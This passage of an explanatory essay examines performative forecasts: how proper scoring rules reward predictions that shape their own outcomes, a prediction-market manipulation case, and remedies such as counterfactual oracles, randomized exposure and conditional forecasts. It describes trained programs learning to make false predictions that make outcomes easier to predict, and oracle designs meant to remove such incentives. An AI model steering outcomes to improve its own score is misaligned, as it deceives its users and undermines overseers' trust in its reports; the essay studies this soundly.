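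A rule that allowed only correct forecasts would not remove the incentive to push outcomes to extremes. The 60% forecast is also correct, but it scores much worse than the other two. The 10% and 90% forecasts tie only because they are equally far from 50%. If the lower one were 20%, it would score 0.68, and a source choosing between correct forecasts would score best by announcing 90%.

### How far the best forecast is from the truth

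Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the response function is drawn at random from a suitably broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. This holds for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule.

Suppose the correct forecast is 70%, and each extra ten points in the announcement add two points to the real risk. When the source exaggerates slightly, the penalty for error grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain in predictability grows in direct proportion to it, so a small enough exaggeration always improves the expected score. The source scores best by announcing about 76.7%, which makes the real risk 71.3%. Its expected Brier score improves only from 0.210 to 0.207, but its forecast is now more than five points too high.

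The gap between the best-scoring forecast and the real probability has a limit:

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L × ‖g(p)‖ / γ

L is the largest slope of the response function, so it measures the source's influence. The term g(p) measures how quickly an honest forecaster's expected score changes as the probabilities change, and γ measures how sharply the rule punishes small errors near p. For the Brier score and a single probability, this simplifies to

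gap ≤ L × |p − 0.5| ≤ L / 2

If L is 0.2, as in the 70% example, the gap is at most ten percentage points. The gap is largest when the correct forecast is 87.5%. The source then announces 100%, and the real risk is 90%.

The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, gives a tighter limit of about 0.22 × L, but the source still pushes the bank in the same direction. On the bank-run function, the source gets its best logarithmic score by announcing a risk of about 97%, when the real risk is about 94%.

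Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated sources that choose the best-scoring forecast. With two outcomes and a straight-line response, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated response functions, the average distance between the announced and real probabilities was 0.10, and the middle half lay between 0.04 and 0.14. A source that overstates one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understates another's by seven has a distance of about 0.10. The researchers conclude that errors above 5 to 10% are common in their toy setting. The simulated responses were not based on the behaviour of real readers, so nobody knows how common such errors are in other settings.

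### Rules that narrow the gap

For a yes-or-no question, a scorer who knows L can design a proper rule that makes the gap as small as she likes. Oesterheld and colleagues propose a rule whose penalties grow exponentially with the announced probability. If L is 0.5 and the scorer wants a gap of at most one percentage point, a small error near 67% must be penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. A source would then have little reason to be careful about forecasts near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has the same kind of defect.

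Such a rule also favours either the highest or the lowest of several correct forecasts. A scorer who wanted to avoid runs could choose the version that favours the lowest, but that version would put nearly all of its penalties on errors in forecasts close to 0%.

With three or more outcomes, such as a bank suffering a run, being taken over or carrying on as before, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. The proof constructs a response function under which the source loses little score by misstating the balance between two outcomes, and the misstatement moves the real probabilities in another direction that earns a higher score. The proven unavoidable error is small, about a quarter of a percentage point when L is 0.2, although the true minimum may be larger. A scorer might still find a rule that is good enough.

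### Deliberate manipulation

A source may work out how its readers will react and choose its forecast accordingly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world in this way. But few sources can predict their readers' reactions well enough to calculate which forecast would score best. Manipulation is much easier for someone who controls the event.

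On 31 July 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, settled its first case of alleged manipulation in a prediction market. George Santos, a former congressman, had traded Kalshi contracts on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on 24 February. The CFTC said he "controlled" this event, according to Foley & Lardner (2026).

Mondaq's *CFTC Targets George Santos For Manipulative Trading In State Of The Union* gives the sequence of posts and trades. Santos began buying "Yes" contracts on 12 February. On 22 February he asked on X what kind of suit he should wear to the address. The price of "Yes" rose sharply within hours, and he sold all his contracts at a profit. The next day he posted that his trip had become a nightmare, and the price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and the price rose again.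 About 40 minutes later he started buying "No". On the day of the address he posted that he was watching it on an airport television. The price of "No" rose, and he sold at a profit.

Santos agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and accept a three-year trading ban. His lawyer said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the Washington Examiner's *George Santos pays $35,000 to settle suspicious Kalshi trades*. The regulator made findings about posts that moved the price but did not establish that he missed the speech to win a bet. Still, he could have made either side of the market correct by deciding whether to go, and anyone who treated the price as an independent forecast would have been relying partly on Santos's announcements.

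People can also tamper with the measurement that settles a bet. In April 2026, French police were investigating whether someone had interfered with a weather instrument at Charles de Gaulle Airport to win a bet on Polymarket (Allyn 2026, *U.S. looks into regulating prediction market sites like Kalshi and Polymarket*).

Santos had money at stake, and a source with such an interest may accept a worse score. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely. The local forecaster is related to the owner of the indoor venue. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 30%, and the mayor will move the ceremony indoors at 40%. Announcing 40% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.01, so even if the mayor paid her £100 for each point of Brier score, the lie would cost her only £1 on average. The venue's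 owner could easily offer her more.

Boutilier proposes adjusting the forecaster's pay according to what she gains or loses from the mayor's decision, so that honesty again earns her the highest total reward. This works fully only if the mayor knows how much she stands to gain. An assistant rating a financial newsletter would rarely know whether its owner had bet against the bank's shares.

### Choosing claims that one can move

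A source can also improve its record by choosing which claims to publish, even if all its forecasts are honest. Suppose a newsletter follows 100 banks. Depositors at ten of them read it closely, and for each of those banks a published forecast of a 90% chance of a run would be correct. Nobody at the other 90 reads it, and their risk of a run is 60% whatever it writes. If the newsletter publishes correct forecasts for all 100 banks, its expected Brier score is 0.225. If it covers only the ten whose depositors read it, its expected score improves to 0.09.

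The newsletter might do this innocently, because its editor prefers to write about banks that his readers use. A rival that saw the announcements and scored its own forecasts on the same ten banks could do equally well, so comparing sources on the same questions would remove the newsletter's advantage, though it would not undo the runs.

Kalshi, a prediction market, prohibits people from trading on outcomes over which they have direct or indirect influence. According to a CFTC notice carried by Mondo Visione, Kalshi found in May 2025 that a political candidate had apparently traded on his own candidacy. It fined him $2,246.36, including his $246.36 gain from the trades, and suspended him for five years. Kalshi could enforce its rule because a candidate's influence over his own candidacy is obvious. A newsletter's influence over a bank is harder to establish, and banning forecasts about every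 outcome that readers might affect would exclude many useful warnings.

### Selection without intent

A rating system can favour sources that move their own outcomes, even if no source intends to or knows that it does. Suppose there are 100 newsletters, and each covers many similar banks in its own region, where everybody reads it and responds as in the bank-run example. A quarter always announce a 10% risk, a quarter 60%, a quarter 90% and a quarter 100%. Every year the 20 newsletters with the worst scores close, and 20 new ones open and copy the forecasts of those with the best scores.

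If luck plays no part, the number of newsletters that announce runs as certain grows from 25 to 45, 65, 85 and then 100 over four years, even though no editor ever changes a forecast. By then they are the only newsletters left, and the share of banks that suffer runs has risen from about 64% to 95%.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found the same effect in machine learning. They asked a program to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best honest prediction for each was zero. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other would stop varying in the next round and become easy to predict. Under ordinary training, programs didn't exploit this. When the researchers instead trained several programs at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best, programs often learnt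 to make the false prediction, although the measure of success hadn't changed.

In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, the same selection step made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Because recommendations changed users by design in the simulation, the result shows that selection can increase such effects, but not how large they are in real services.

They also tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that a program would not benefit later from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. It would not help with the newsletters either, because a newsletter whose claim causes a run gets credit for that same claim. Even if editors swapped regions after every forecast, those who announced certain runs would keep the best scores.

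Intent matters for deciding whom to punish, but the scores don't show it. The manipulator, the editor who writes about his readers' banks, and the newsletter that survived selection can all have excellent records for the same reason, yet a rule against lying would catch only the manipulator.

### Methods that lead to correct forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote mainly about *oracle AI*, a proposed system that answers questions but doesn't pursue goals of its own. They want it to report what it believes without trying to influence events, and they describe several ways to reward this.

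One method is repeated retraining, as in the earlier newspaper example. It can settle only at a fixed point, because training does not reward the model for changing the outcomes. But a company could instead use the same scores to have the model try many announcements and learn the average score of each. On the bank-run function, this model would learn to announce that a run is certain. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, a company that retrains properly could still bring the problem back by testing several training methods and keeping the one with the best total score.

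Another is *no-regret learning*. A forecaster's regret is the difference between its score and the expected score, on the same outcomes, of a forecaster who knew the real probabilities but not the results. When a source announces that a run is certain, the best forecast would have been 94.6%, with an expected Brier score of 0.0511. The source's expected score is 0.0540, so its regret is about 0.003 per forecast. A source that announces 10% or 90% has no regret on average. The source with the best Brier score therefore does worse on regret than either honest source. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a forecaster's average regret shrinks to zero exactly when its average error does.

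Prediction markets can work because each trader has only a small influence. In the model, the market's forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by how much money each has. If traders are scored by the Brier rule and the market is in equilibrium, a trader with a share w of the money has an error of at most

w × L / 2

The steepest slope of the bank-run function is about 1.25, so a trader with 1% of the money would be wrong by at most 0.6 percentage points. If every trader is small, the market's forecast is also close to correct. This assumes that all traders know the response function and can influence the outcome only through their trades. Santos didn't need a large share of the market, because he could influence the outcome by posting on X or by staying away from the address.

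These methods lead to correct or nearly correct forecasts, but they don't determine which one. With retraining, that depends on the first announcement. A source that always announces 90% has as little regret as one that always announces 10%, and a market of small traders could settle near either. Oesterheld and colleagues think the system is safer if it doesn't choose between fixed points to serve a goal. But these methods also don't favour the forecast that leaves 90 of 100 banks without a run over the one that leaves only 10. The researchers suggest that one could use such a system only for questions with a single, desirable fixed point, which would exclude the question about this bank.

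## Keeping track records clear of the model's influence

Leaving a question out is also the simplest way to protect a track record. If an assistant rates sources only on claims that exposure can't affect, such as whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow, repeating a source's claims can't improve its rating. The other remedies keep reflexive claims but change which ones count, or which part of a claim is scored.

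### Leaving reflexive claims out

To identify reflexive claims and exclude them, a scorekeeper can ask who is able to change the outcome, whether those people will probably see the claim before it resolves, and whether enough of them would then act differently. She can keep a forecast of last month's inflation, because the month is over even if the figure isn't out yet. She would exclude a forecast that a bank will fail this month, because depositors who see it might withdraw their money.

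If she applied these questions strictly, she would exclude almost every claim about what people will do, so she also has to ask whether the effect is large enough to matter. Suppose one newsletter gives a 60% chance that a town's shops will run out of toilet paper this week, and another gives 20%. The higher forecast has the better expected Brier score only if the real chance is above 40%, the midpoint between the two. If she thinks the chance is 25% without exposure and at most 35% with it, the 20% forecast has the better expected score either way, so she can keep the claim, although exposure could shrink that forecast's lead from 0.12 to 0.04. If the range is 30% to 45%, exposure could change which newsletter is expected to score better, so she should leave the claim out.

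In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a similar test for questions to an oracle AI. They call a question *top answer preserving* if the same answer would score best whether the oracle replies or stays silent. They think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

Both tests require estimating the effect of exposure. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, look for this effect by giving different predictions to different groups and comparing the outcomes. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the predictions are affecting them.

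Small effects take many cases to detect. By the usual standards for experiments (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), detecting a rise in the bank failure rate from 50% to 70% takes about 90 banks in each group, and detecting a rise from 2% to 5% takes nearly 600. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for settings where the experiment is too small to detect an effect. Finding no effect in such a setting does not show that the claim is safe to keep.

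Excluding claims that can come true or false because they are spread does the most harm where users most need a rating. A newsletter's record on rain and inflation is little evidence of whether it can spot a weak bank, but the assistant would have no other record to use. The newsletter could also raise a false alarm about a different bank every week without lowering its rating. An assistant can limit these problems by keeping separate ratings for each topic and treating every source as unrated on bank failures.

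Exclusion would then discard some good evidence, including both the failures and the survivals in the earlier example of warnings about weak and strong banks. Moderate exposure barely changed what a bank's failure revealed about the source, and it made a bank's survival stronger evidence against the source.

### Forecasts nobody has read yet

A source can prove that it made a forecast without letting anyone read it before the event. It combines the forecast with a long random number and runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. It publishes the fingerprint on a dated page, then reveals the forecast and the number after the event so that anyone can check that they produce the same fingerprint. Without the random number, a reader could work out the forecast early by trying every value from 0% to 100% until one produced the published fingerprint.

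The source must also open every forecast it seals. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of results, so someone who seals a list for each combination is certain to have one perfect list to open.

Sealing a forecast keeps it from affecting the outcome, but the forecaster can still affect the outcome by other means. A newsletter could seal a 90% forecast of a bank run and then spend the month frightening depositors in its ordinary articles. Sealing also makes an honest source's warning useless, and few newsletters could sell subscriptions to forecasts that nobody may read until it is too late to act on them.

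An assistant could instead score published claims that it did not repeat. But these are a poor sample of what a source knows, because they may have come from sources the assistant already distrusted or concerned banks that no user asked about. Other media may also have spread them.

X's Community Notes, where users rate explanatory notes that other users attach to posts, uses some ratings without counting them towards the rater's record. According to Community Notes' *contributor scores*, a rating generally counts towards that record only if the rater made it before the note first received a verdict. Later ratings still help decide whether the note is labelled helpful, but the rater can't earn credit by copying the label. An assistant could similarly show users a newsletter's latest claim while basing the newsletter's rating on claims whose outcomes the assistant was less likely to have affected.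 Some feedback remains under X's rule, because early ratings help determine the verdict that they are later compared with.

### Rewarding an answer only if nobody read it

Armstrong and O'Rourke's design lets people read most answers and uses the rest for scoring. The oracle's reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

F is the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², where higher scores are better. E is the event that a random draw erases the answer before anyone sees it, and I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise.

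When people read the answer, the reward is zero however accurate it was. The oracle can affect its reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes the draw as a biased coin that puts the system into "read mode" or "reward mode". In read mode, a forecast that a company will go bankrupt within a week might scare off investors and come true, but the system would gain nothing from it. The system can gain from being right only in reward mode, when no investor sees the forecast.

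Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 invented companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody read the forecasts. If people did read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of its unread value plus 60% of the forecast. A company with an unread profit of 6 and a forecast of 6 therefore made 7.8. The correct public forecast for that company would have been 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. They trained a small neural network only on answers that were erased before anyone read them, and its error fell to zero on those answers but not on answers that people read. The remaining error is acceptable in a track record meant to exclude the effects of publicity, but it matters to readers who want to know what will happen.

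An assistant could use the same method on newsletters. It would collect their forecasts privately, withhold a random 5% from all users, and rate the newsletters only on the withheld forecasts. If it handled 4,000 questions a month about whether particular shops would have particular goods, it would get about 200 scores and still answer the other 3,800 questions. Because it picks the withheld forecasts at random, they are a fair sample of all the forecasts it collected.

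The scoring has to be automatic, because anyone who scored an erased forecast by hand before the event would have to read it. The outcome also has to be observable after an erasure. For example, the system can score an answer to "Will this treatment work?" only if doctors try the treatment without having seen the answer. If two questions affect each other, the assistant has to erase both answers. Erasing a forecast about one shop does little good if shoppers read an equally alarming one about the shop next door. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow for this by adding up the scores of several questions under a single draw.

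The design works badly for one large public event. With a 5% chance of erasure, a forecast about a particular bank has a 95% chance of getting no score, and at most it gets one. Exposure elsewhere can still affect that score, because the newsletter has its own readers, and newspapers and other assistants may repeat the claim. Suppose the bank's risk of failure is 2% if nobody hears the rumour and 30% if everyone does, rising in a straight line between the two. If the assistant provides a tenth of the exposure, erasing the claim from its answers lowers the risk only from 30% to 27.2%. This removes the assistant's own influence on the score, but the newsletter still benefits from the rest of the exposure.

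Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar difficulty with two oracles. If the first oracle's answer is erased and people then ask a second oracle the same question, the first has a reason to predict what will happen after people read the second's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should ask again after an answer is erased. A laboratory can enforce that rule on its own systems, but a company can't stop worried depositors from asking a competitor's assistant.

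### Varying exposure at random

An assistant can repeat a claim in some places and not in others, instead of looking for claims that nobody read. Suppose the newsletter that gives a 60% chance of empty shelves issues its warning for 200 similar towns. The assistant repeats the warning in 100 of them, chosen at random, and says nothing in the rest. Shops run out in 45 of the towns where the assistant repeated the warning and in 30 of the towns where it didn't.

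The estimated chance is therefore 45% with exposure and 30% without, so the warning added about 15 percentage points. The table shows both newsletters' scores for each group of towns. Lower scores are better.

| Towns used for scoring | Shops that ran out | Newsletter that said 60% | Newsletter that said 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant repeated the warning | 45% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Assistant said nothing | 30% | 0.30 | 0.22 |

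An ordinary track record, based on towns where people saw the warning, would rank the alarming newsletter first. The towns where people didn't see it give the opposite ranking. There are barely enough of these towns to support that result, because the 95% confidence interval for their rate runs from about 21% to 39%, and the ranking changes at 40%. Ranking two newsletters that disagreed by only ten percentage points would take far more towns.

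The assistant has to vary exposure to the warning by town rather than by household, because shoppers affect each other. If it warned one randomly chosen household, that household might buy a pack early and the shelf would stay full, but warning everyone could empty it. The towns also need to be far enough apart that people from one don't shop in another.

When there are few places to compare, researchers can vary exposure over time instead, but one week's warning affects the next week's sales. In the earlier example of a shop with 1,000 customers, the rumour raised demand from 250 packs to 366. The 116 early buyers each had a spare pack, so demand would be about 39 packs a week lower than usual for the next three weeks. A researcher who compared the week of the warning with the week after would find a difference of 155 packs, although the true effect was 116. Leaving at least three weeks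 without a warning between trials would avoid this error.

Scorekeepers who can't run an experiment have to use existing records. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn that these may not reveal what effect the predictions had if a fixed rule produced each one. Suppose a bank's risk of a run is x% without a forecast, each percentage point in a newsletter's forecast adds half a point, and the newsletter always announces x%. A bank with an x of 40 then has a real risk of 60%. Someone who saw only the records could conclude either that forecasts have no effect and the risk is always 1.5 times x, or that only the forecast matters and the risk is always 1.5 times the number announced. If the newsletter announced 0% for that bank, the real risk would be 40%, but the first theory would predict 60% and the second would predict 0%.

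Adding a little randomness to the announced forecasts makes it possible to measure their effect on the outcome. If the newsletter announced 50% for a similar bank, the risk there would be 65%, and comparing the two banks would reveal the half-point effect. In simulations based on American census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues gave a learning program records with no such randomness. The program attributed the whole outcome to the predictions, and did worse under a new set of predictions than a program that ignored the old ones. Adding even a little random noise to the original predictions fixed this.

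Experiments of this kind show only the effects of forecasts close to those already tried. One can't work out from the two banks what a forecast of 0% would do without assuming that the response is a straight line. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing predictions gradually. They also note that few public datasets record predictions. An assistant would therefore need its own log of which claim it showed, where and when, and how likely it had been to show it.

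An experiment on an assistant's own users may still give misleading results about everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that affect a sample, such as an app's existing users, differently from the wider population. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the prediction while the population does the opposite. For example, users who read that turnout will be low might stay home, while campaigners who hear the forecast bring out enough other voters to raise turnout. Rodemann and colleagues also find a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

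The most serious objection to random exposure is ethical. Spreading a bank rumour in 50 random towns could ruin the bank. An assistant can reduce the harm by only withholding claims it would otherwise have shown, but withholding a correct warning also hurts people. The method is easiest to justify for claims where a mistake in either direction would mean only an extra trip to the shops.

### One forecast if the claim spreads, another if it doesn't

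A source can allow for exposure by making two forecasts, such as "a 30% chance of failure if the assistant repeats this warning, and 2% if it doesn't". The scorekeeper then scores the forecast whose condition was met. Climate scientists already make conditional forecasts like these, giving a separate temperature projection for each level of future pollution.

Splitting a forecast in this way can make a correct answer possible where none existed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The government orders people to keep apart whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and the order always prevents them. As with the regulator's cut-off for rescuing banks, no single number can be right. But a forecast that many infections are certain without an order and impossible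 with one is correct whatever the government decides.

According to the paper's first theorem, if we know only which things in the situation can influence which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only when the forecast has no effect on the outcome except through the stated condition. In the example, the government's order meets this requirement, but "the assistant repeats the warning" may not, because depositors also react to the number they read. To meet it, the source and the scorekeeper would have to agree on the exact wording users would see and keep the two forecasts away from the depositors.

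Honest conditional forecasts can still score worse than dishonest ones if the assistant uses them to decide what to do. The following shop example adapts the paper's main example, which builds on earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. An assistant can either warn the manager about next month's supplies, leaving time to order more, or stay silent. The shelves have a 50% chance of staying full with the warning and 25% without it, and the assistant picks the option with the better forecast.

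If a source honestly reports the chances with and without a warning, the assistant publishes the warning and the source's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the source falsely says the chance with a warning is only 20%, the assistant stays silent and the source's forecast of 25% is correct. Its expected score improves to about 0.19, because a 25% event is easier to predict than a 50% one. Nobody finds out that the 20% was false, and the shelves are half as likely to stay full as they would have been with the warning.

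A second theorem shows that the problem is general. Even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the stated condition, no ordinary scoring rule of practical interest makes honesty the best policy for every way of choosing between the options. Letting the assistant sometimes choose at random isn't enough to fix this. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant chooses at random a third of the time, and a source that gives a wrong forecast for each option still expects to score better than an honest one.

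Random choice works if the scorekeeper also divides each score by the probability of the option the assistant took. Suppose the assistant takes the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Scores for the rarer option then count ten times as much, which exactly offsets their rarity. On average, a source gets the sum of its scores on both options, whichever one the assistant prefers. The honest source expects 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. The dishonest one expects a worse score, 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53, because its false forecast of 20% now counts toward the total.

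*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns this into contracts that people can trade. A normal contract might pay $1 if the shelves stay full. Here, the contract pays $10 if the assistant takes the 10% option and the shelves stay full, and nothing otherwise. Its expected value in dollars still equals the chance of full shelves under that option. Traders don't have to know the probabilities of the options, as long as they trust that none is zero.

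The drawback is that luck has a large effect on such scores. If a source gives a 25% chance that the shelves will stay full under the rarer option, and they do, its Brier score of 0.56 counts as 5.6. If that option were chosen only 1% of the time, the same score would count as 56, and one surprise could outweigh years of good forecasts.

The conditional-forecasts paper has a different solution for groups of similar cases, which is to score only the gap between the forecast and the real chance. The scorekeeper doesn't know the real chance, but can estimate the squared gap from n cases in which the same condition applied:

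estimated squared gap = (s − p)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

Here p is the forecast and s is the share of cases in which the event happened. The subtraction allows for luck, since even a perfect forecast will usually differ a little from the observed share. Suppose a newsletter had forecast empty shelves in 60% of the 200 towns if the assistant repeated the warning, and 25% if it didn't. Its estimated squared gaps are 0.0200 for the first forecast and 0.0004 for the second. The newsletter's forecast was accurate for what would happen if the assistant didn't repeat the warning, but it overestimated the effect of repeating it.

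Like regret, this score gives a source no reason to make outcomes easier to predict. But the formula needs at least two similar cases under each condition, since it divides by zero with only one, so a scorekeeper with a single bank can't use it.

The paper also suggests rewarding the source for the result of the decision, with a small bonus for accuracy. In the shop example, a source could earn 1 point if the shelves stay full, plus a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − its Brier score). The honest source expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, and the dishonest one 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41. This works as long as the bonus is too small to outweigh the difference between the two options, so somebody has to know that difference beforehand. The method is a sensible way to reward an adviser but works less well as a trust rating, because a source can earn most of the points by recommending the right option for the wrong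 reasons.

All of these methods are theoretical, and the paper acknowledges that the requirement in its first theorem may be hard to justify in practice. It also mentions a proposal by Hudson (2025) in which several forecasters compete and one forecaster's gain is another's loss. Making an outcome easier to predict then gives a forecaster no advantage over rivals who predict it equally well.

### Scoring the parts that exposure can't move

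A prediction that a bank will fail usually rests on claims about the bank's condition at the time, which spreading the prediction can't change. A scorekeeper can ask each source for the chance that the bank's losses on 31 December exceeded 10% of its assets. Suppose the alarmist newsletter says 80% in January, the sober one says 20%, and the accounts published in March put the losses at 4%. The alarmist newsletter's squared error is 0.64 and the sober one's is 0.04. If a run had destroyed the bank in February, scoring the same two numbers as forecasts of failure would have swapped these errors.

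For example, a scorekeeper could have checked the January 2023 tweets about Silicon Valley Bank's losses and uninsured deposits against the bank's accounts, without deciding how much the tweets contributed to the run.

For a shortage warning, the fixed parts include the stock in the warehouse on Monday morning and the deliveries already on the road. For a turnout forecast, they include the number of postal votes officials have already received. Outcomes in the near future can also be nearly fixed. The conditional-forecasts paper cites researchers who predicted Covid-19 figures in Germany and Poland over periods too short for new public health measures to make much difference. Many people who would test positive the following week had presumably already caught the virus. But even a forecast for the next day can affect the outcome if it concerns a bank that can lose a quarter of its deposits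 in a day.

The scorekeeper has to fix the date and valuation method in advance, as with any claim about insolvency. She also has to watch for warnings that change the measurement. Suppose routine inspections find 60% of a bank's hidden losses, while inspectors who have read an alarming newsletter search harder and find 90%. If two banks each have hidden losses of £100 million and the newsletter warns about only one, that bank will report £90 million and the other £60 million, so the warning will seem accurate even though the losses are equal. Scheduling inspections before the warning and using the same procedure for every bank avoids this.

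Anyone can copy published accounts, so a source should get credit only for what it says before they appear, and only if it does better than a simple projection from the previous year's accounts. But even a source that gets every figure right may not know whether the bank will fail. In the Diamond–Dybvig example, the bank whose investments grew by 20% would survive 45 withdrawals and face a run after 46. Two analysts could agree on everything in its accounts but disagree about how many depositors would panic. Scoring the fixed parts therefore measures how well a source can find vulnerable banks, but not whether it can predict which of them will have a run.

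### The remedies applied to three claims

The table assumes that a newsletter makes each claim in public and that an assistant can decide whether to repeat it.

| Remedy | "This bank will fail by June" | "Shops here will run out of toilet paper by Saturday" | "Turnout in this city will be below 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the claim out | Easy, but users lose the rating they most need | Sensible only where exposure could change which source scores better | Sensible if the sources' forecasts are close together |
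| Score only unread forecasts | Poor. There is one outcome, and other media spread the rumour | Good. There are many towns and weeks, and an erased answer costs little | Fair for many local elections, poor for one that the national media cover |
| Vary exposure at random | Unacceptable, because the test could cause a run | Good, with whole towns and quiet weeks between trials | Feasible across cities, but it could change who wins |
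| Ask for two forecasts | The source can give both, but one case is too few to score them reliably | Good when the assistant also varies exposure at random | Needs many similar cities, and has the same problem of changing results |
| Score the fixed parts | The best option. Use losses and uninsured deposits on a date before the rumour | Good. Use Monday's stock and the deliveries already on the road | Weak. Postal votes are fixed, but most people have yet to decide whether to vote |

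## How a model can report a claim that its report will affect

An assistant with perfect trust ratings still has to decide what to tell its users. Suppose there is a rumour that a bank is about to fail, and a customer asks the assistant whether her money is safe there. A million other customers ask the same question that week and get the same answer. Her own decision will hardly affect the bank, but the assistant's answer could, because it will guide a million decisions.

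Suppose also that depositors respond as in the bank-run example, so that a forecast of a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of a run would be correct if the assistant announced it. If the assistant says nothing, the rumour alone produces a 50% risk. The assistant could announce that 50%, pick one of the three correct forecasts, give a range, or avoid forecasting a run.

### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

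In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposes an oracle that works out which answer would best predict events in an imaginary world where users always see a blank screen, then shows that answer to its real users. Like Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle, it can't improve its score by frightening people, but it doesn't require some answers to actually be erased, as theirs does.

Users therefore never lose an answer, but the predictions are harder to learn because the real records contain no blank screens. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people got an answer to an unrelated question, which told them no more than a blank screen would have. As with real erasures, the answers are harder to interpret if people who see a blank screen consult a second oracle. Bank customers probably would, so the 50% risk is for a week in which this assistant gives them no answer but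 they can still get one elsewhere.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes a world in which nobody reads it. The customer knew when she asked that she would read the answer, and she has to act in a world where she has read it. He attributes the approach to two earlier works, including *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

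A forecast that ignores its own effect can be very wrong, as the jammed bridge shows. Suppose the chance of a jam is 80% if the traffic app publishes no forecast. Publishing that 80% figure lowers the chance to 32%, so a driver who cancelled her trip because of it would probably have had a clear road. The error is much smaller for the bank, because announcing a 50% risk produces a real risk of 47.6%. But about 48 of 100 such banks would then have runs, whereas a forecast of 10% would have been exactly right and led to only ten.

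### The disinterested predictor

*The Scientist AI* comes from LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that wants to build AI systems that understand the world without preferring one outcome to another. A later paper from the group, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), sets out the theory and calls a predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Such a predictor's probabilities depend on its data, its starting assumptions and the kinds of explanation it can consider, but not on whether anyone would like the effects of publishing them. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for instance because it has too little data.

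The training data separate what people say from what is true. A post about a failing bank is recorded as "this account posted on this date that the bank is failing", and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the bank is failing. A thousand copies of the post are recorded as a thousand acts of posting, and one frightening message might explain them as well as a real failure would. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people read its answers. If its forecast of a bank run causes one, that run can enter the data for a later version, but it can't improve the score of the version that made the forecast.

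Bengio and colleagues want a predictor to take the effects of its answers into account, even though it has no stake in those effects. Their predictor treats the release of an answer as an event that changes the world, and the released number should be a fixed point, meaning that it is correct once released. That rules out the 50% answer but allows 10%, 60% and 90%. A separate program, the *scaffold*, chooses which of these to release by explicit rules that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues allow a rule of choosing the answer with the lowest predicted chance of harm, which here is 10%. If no number would be correct once released, the scaffold can release one that comes close.

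The scaffold can also withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with silence. If the scaffold stays silent, this bank has even odds of a run. Announcing 90% would raise the odds to 9 to 1, so a scaffold that allowed the odds to double at most would block that answer. It would release an answer of 10%, which would lower the odds to 1 to 9. Bengio and colleagues note that this comparison assumes silence is the cautious choice. That assumption may fail in a bank scare, because people can take a refusal to discuss a bank as bad news.

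The paper's main safety theorem offers little protection against bank runs. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, but only for harms that require many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if a predictor misjudges 100 of its replies to each of them. A single mistaken answer, repeated to a million depositors, could start a bank run, and the theorem does not cover honest mistakes of this kind. The design is also unfinished, since the paper says what the separation of facts from reports must achieve but gives no complete method for achieving it.

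### A range instead of a number

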